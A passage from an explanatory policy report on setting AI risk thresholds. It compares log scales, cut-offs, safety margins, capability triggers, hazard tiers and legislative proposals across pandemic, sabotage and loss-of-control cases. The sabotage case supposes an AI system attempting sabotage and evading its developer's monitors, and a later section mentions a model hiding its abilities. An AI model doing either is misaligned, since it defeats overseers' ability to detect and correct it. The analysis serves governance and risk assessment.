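A second repair is to replace the five-level scales with the open-ended logarithmic ones described earlier. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year is then 3 points. The pandemic scores 4 (−4 for its probability plus 8 for its deaths) and the sabotage scores 4.6 (−5.3 + 9.9). Both exceed the limit, and their scores rank them correctly by expected deaths. Ordinary scores often fail to do this, as the earlier example of three risks showed.

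The gradual loss of control has no score on this scale, because nobody dies and zero has no logarithm. To score it, the assessor has to decide how bad it is compared with death. If losing self-government is a thousandth as bad as dying, the score is 3.9. If it is a hundred-thousandth as bad, the score is 1.9, well below the limit. With ordinary scores, an assessor can leave this comparison implicit in a vague word such as "serious", but with a logarithmic scale the assessor has to make it explicit.

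*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that our appetite for risk may change considerably if we measure harm by its effect on quality of life instead of by lives lost. It recommends using standard severity scales, as far as possible, for loss of life, property damage and economic disruption. Standard scales would make assessments comparable, but people would still have to decide how much property damage is as bad as a death.

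Open-ended scales also give more power to whoever supplies the largest number. An assessor who counted 100 trillion future people would score the sabotage at 8.7 instead of 4.6, and almost every other danger would look trivial beside it. A regulator can prevent this by deciding beforehand whose lives count, but reasonable people won't all accept that decision.

### A declared cut-off

A regulator could also state a probability below which it ignores a risk. This makes a gate much easier to operate, because it rules out disasters that someone has merely imagined. It also gives the lowest probability band a lower limit, as the UK's cut-off does.

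The cut-off is hard to choose. A cut-off of one in 100,000 keeps the pandemic and the gradual loss of control but drops the sabotage, which has four times as many expected deaths as the pandemic. Since at most 8 billion living people could die, that cut-off could exclude a risk of up to 80,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator who didn't want to exclude more than 1,000 would need a cut-off of one in 8 million, but hardly anyone could estimate an AI risk well enough to apply it. A possible compromise is one in a million, which would keep all three cases and exclude at most 8,000 expected deaths a year.

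This cut-off should also apply to the total risk. If a developer ran five systems like the one in the sabotage case, the combined chance of extinction would be about one in 40,000, which exceeds even the stricter-looking UK figure. A developer that assessed the systems one at a time would dismiss the risk from each one.

A cut-off saves effort, but some of the risks it excludes will turn out to be real. It also creates an incentive to argue that a probability falls just below the cut-off. Publishing the estimate and the reasons for it would at least let outsiders challenge the regulator's decision to set a risk aside.

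### A margin based on past mistakes

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, which a developer could base on its own record. Suppose that across 20 earlier models, better prompts and tools later raised test scores by 5 percentage points on average and by 15 in the worst case. If new safeguards become necessary at a score of 50%, a margin based on the average would bring them in at 45%, and one based on the worst case at 35%. The smaller margin might be enough for a reparable harm, but the larger one makes more sense for an irreversible harm.

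The same method works for probabilities. If experts' estimates have typically been wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator with a limit of one in 10,000 could act when the estimate reaches one in 100,000, a margin of one point on a logarithmic scale.

This repair suits the pandemic well, because developers have tested several generations of models for biological knowledge and can compare early results with later ones. It suits the sabotage much less, because a model that hides its abilities would make past assessments look more accurate than they were. The developer could plant 100 flaws in its own code and count how many its reviewers catch. If they caught 80, they would have missed a fifth, and they might miss more of a capable model's flaws, which could be subtler. There are no past assessments of the gradual loss of control to learn from.

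Past errors may also be a poor guide to the next model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents structured, evidence-based safety arguments as a goal, but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of AI capability. If the next model differs in kind from the last 20, the error in its assessment could be larger than in any of theirs.

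A wider margin also delays more models that were already safe. In the example above, a model that scored 40% would need the extra safeguards under the wider margin but not under the narrower one. Those safeguards could block legitimate requests from biologists.

### Capability triggers derived from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues proposed that a company could start from the level of risk it accepts and work back to the AI ability that would push risk above that level. This repairs a composite threshold because the regulator or company judges probability and severity once, when it sets the trigger. After that, evaluators only have to run a test.

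The pandemic would follow the same pattern as the earlier worked example of a biological attack. The sabotage case is harder to work through but not impossible. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance each year that sabotage leads to extinction. If successful sabotage would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction, the chance of successful sabotage has to stay below one in 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the system would try, it must have less than a 2% chance of getting past the developer's monitoring, because 5% of 2% is one in 1,000. The trigger is then reached when the system evades its monitors in 2% of realistic trials, and evaluators can measure something close to that rate. They can't measure the 5% chance that the system would try, and if it were really 50%, the trigger would have to be 0.2%.

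No test of a single model would work for the gradual loss of control, because the danger comes from how much people depend on AI. A regulator could instead set triggers for dependence, such as the share of benefit decisions made without review by an official, or whether an agency can still do its work for a month with its AI systems switched off. These are much easier to measure than the probability of losing control in 30 years. But nobody has shown which level of dependence is dangerous, so the triggers would be only weakly linked to a stated risk limit.

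*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) follows the same order, with developers defining acceptable levels of risk, analysing their risks and then reducing them to stay within those levels. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also starts from outcomes, focusing on catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks and found that they usually lack a stated limit on risk.

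This repair makes a mistake in the original calculation hard to see, because once the trigger is in a policy, people will remember the 2% and forget the 5% it was based on. A company should therefore publish the calculation with the trigger and redo the calculation whenever an input changes.

### Risk tiers and a common hazard scale

Several published proposals combine these repairs. Developers already use two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A model first crosses an "enabling capability threshold", which means it has an ability that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based on the model's abilities, the likely effectiveness of safeguards and how well society could cope. The first step works like a gate, so a low probability of harm cannot offset crossing the threshold. The second step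 is a composite judgement, often with no stated rule for combining the factors, so it has most of the problems of composite thresholds.

Each developer also draws its tiers differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to lay the foundations for a standard set. It argued that the variety had allowed useful experiments but made it hard to see the overall risk and each developer's contribution to it. Standard tiers would let a regulator compare "High" ratings from different companies. To add the risks up, the regulator would also need each tier to correspond to a range of probabilities and harms. The initiative said that a complete standard would take further work.

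*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, would have the government set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would do this work. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies developing the most advanced models would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level while it was still in development.

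The proposal is modeled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The nuclear categories depend mainly on whether the consequences of an uncontrolled release could reach the immediate area, the whole site or beyond it. A facility that could contaminate a town doesn't move to a lower category because an accident is unlikely. Biosafety levels depend on factors such as how easily a pathogen spreads and how severe the disease is. If the agencies copied this approach for AI, the hazard level would act as a gate for severe harm, and the strength of the safeguards would address its probability.

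The pandemic would fit such a scale easily. The sabotage might fit under loss of control, and examiners with full access to a company's models and facilities would be more likely to find it than outsiders who arrive after an incident. The gradual loss of control would probably fall outside the scale, because the examiners would work strictly on national security. Testing the levels against real incidents also leaves the highest level untested, because the incidents so far are intrusions and near misses. A scale that fits them well could still be wrong about that level.

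The analogy with nuclear facilities also has limits. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a building, and the amount doesn't change overnight. A model's abilities depend on the tools and prompts people give it, and a new technique could move it up a level after its release. If its weights were already public, nobody could add the safeguards for the higher level.

Congress also has three bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models evaluated and blocked. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government standards.

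The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to covert sabotage and dependence, the two cases that other approaches tend to miss. It would let CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A minimum level of oversight would make covert sabotage harder. It also comes closer than anything else in these proposals to limiting dependence, though it would apply to the development of frontier models and not to courts or ministries. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

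Another kind of hybrid lets companies choose their safeguards but limits the resulting risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its illustrative scenario with three companies, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if they all go at full speed and about 40% under the cap. If the full-speed figure is 25% instead, the cap lowers it to 10%. These inputs are assumptions, so the results aren't evidence that a cap would work this well, but they show that a cap can cut a risk by more than half and still leave it thousands of times higher than a nuclear regulator would accept.

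### Scores that people adjust to get the verdict they want

All of these repairs depend on honest inputs, and the people who supply the inputs often want a particular answer. Suppose a company has to act when the average of five scores is 4 or more. The pandemic averages 4.2, so an assessor who lowers two scores from 5 to 4 brings the average down to 3.8, and the company no longer has to act. Neither change would look unreasonable to a colleague. On the logarithmic scale, the assessor would have to cut the estimated probability or death toll by more than a factor of ten, which is easier to notice and harder to defend. But even a cut that large may not be hard to defend where honest experts already disagree by a factor of 100.

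A gate can depend heavily on how one word is interpreted. If the company has to investigate any "irreversible" harm, someone will argue that a model's theft isn't irreversible because the police might recover every copy. Capability triggers are vulnerable to weak testing, since evaluators who spend a day on a test will usually find less than those who spend a month. The easiest way to stay under a cut-off is to divide a risk into smaller ones.

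The company can take some precautions with little effort. It can write down the limit before it sees the estimate, give the scoring to people whose pay doesn't depend on the release, and publish each input separately so outsiders can see which one changed. Another option is to have two teams assess the risk and act if either finds it too high. If each team independently misses a real danger 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, this cuts the misses to 4% but raises the false alarms to 19%. The extra false alarms seem worth accepting for an extinction risk, but not for a minor fault in a chatbot.

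Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has an incentive to please it, so government examiners would probably be harder to influence. They could still come to share the outlook of the company staff they work with every day.

### Who should set the limit?

Developers know the most about their models, and they can update a limit faster than a legislature. But they profit from a loose limit, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. They also have no special method for choosing the limit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it defined its thresholds at the time and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". That admission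 was honest, but it undermines the argument that technical expertise entitles developers to choose.

The industry partly agrees. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, says that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that the final decision about acceptable trade-offs requires public debate and "appropriate governance structures". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly, agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as they learn from experience. That is sensible for common incidents, but a rare catastrophe could leave no chance to revise the rules, so the initial rules would have to be strict enough before anyone has experienced one.

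A committee of British MPs has made the most direct case for public authority. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by researchers, must decide which risks society should accept. It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and another was insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The AI Security Institute, the UK's main centre of expertise, cannot fill these gaps by itself. It said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

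There is also a practical reason for a public body to set the limit, since only a public body can set one for the whole industry. Suppose society accepts a one-in-10,000 annual chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. If ten companies each run four models with independent risks, each model's equal share of that chance is one in 400,000. No company could work out its share without knowing how many other models there were, and every company would have a reason to claim a larger one. The regulator would also have to reduce the shares when an eleventh company entered the industry.

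Regulators may lack the staff to check a developer's claims, or become too cautious because the public blames them for disasters but not for delayed medicines. A government might also block models to punish companies it dislikes. Setting the limit publicly in advance reduces that last danger, because a company could then challenge an order that the limit didn't justify.

Asking the public directly would give the limit more legitimacy, but people find it hard to say whether they would accept a risk of one in 10,000 or one in a million. A poll by the newsletter Transformer, for example, found that US voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, but that doesn't show how much risk they would accept. People can give more useful answers to questions about what matters to them, such as whether losing self-government is worse than an economic collapse, whether future generations should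 count, or how many useful products they would give up to avoid one disaster. Legislators could use those answers to choose the outcomes and the acceptable risk, and leave regulators to derive the capability triggers. Jackson and colleagues warn, however, that technical questions about risk models are hard to separate from questions about who builds and checks them. For example, an official who decides which routes to a pandemic the model includes also influences how strict the limit is.

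Any national limit will cover only part of the danger. The British committee points out that most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of SAC, 2026) has its own appendix of principles for grading risks and includes preventing loss of control in its general principles. If one country treats a model as a top-level hazard and another does not, a developer may be able to release it from the second. The British committee is collecting evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when the UK holds the G20 presidency.
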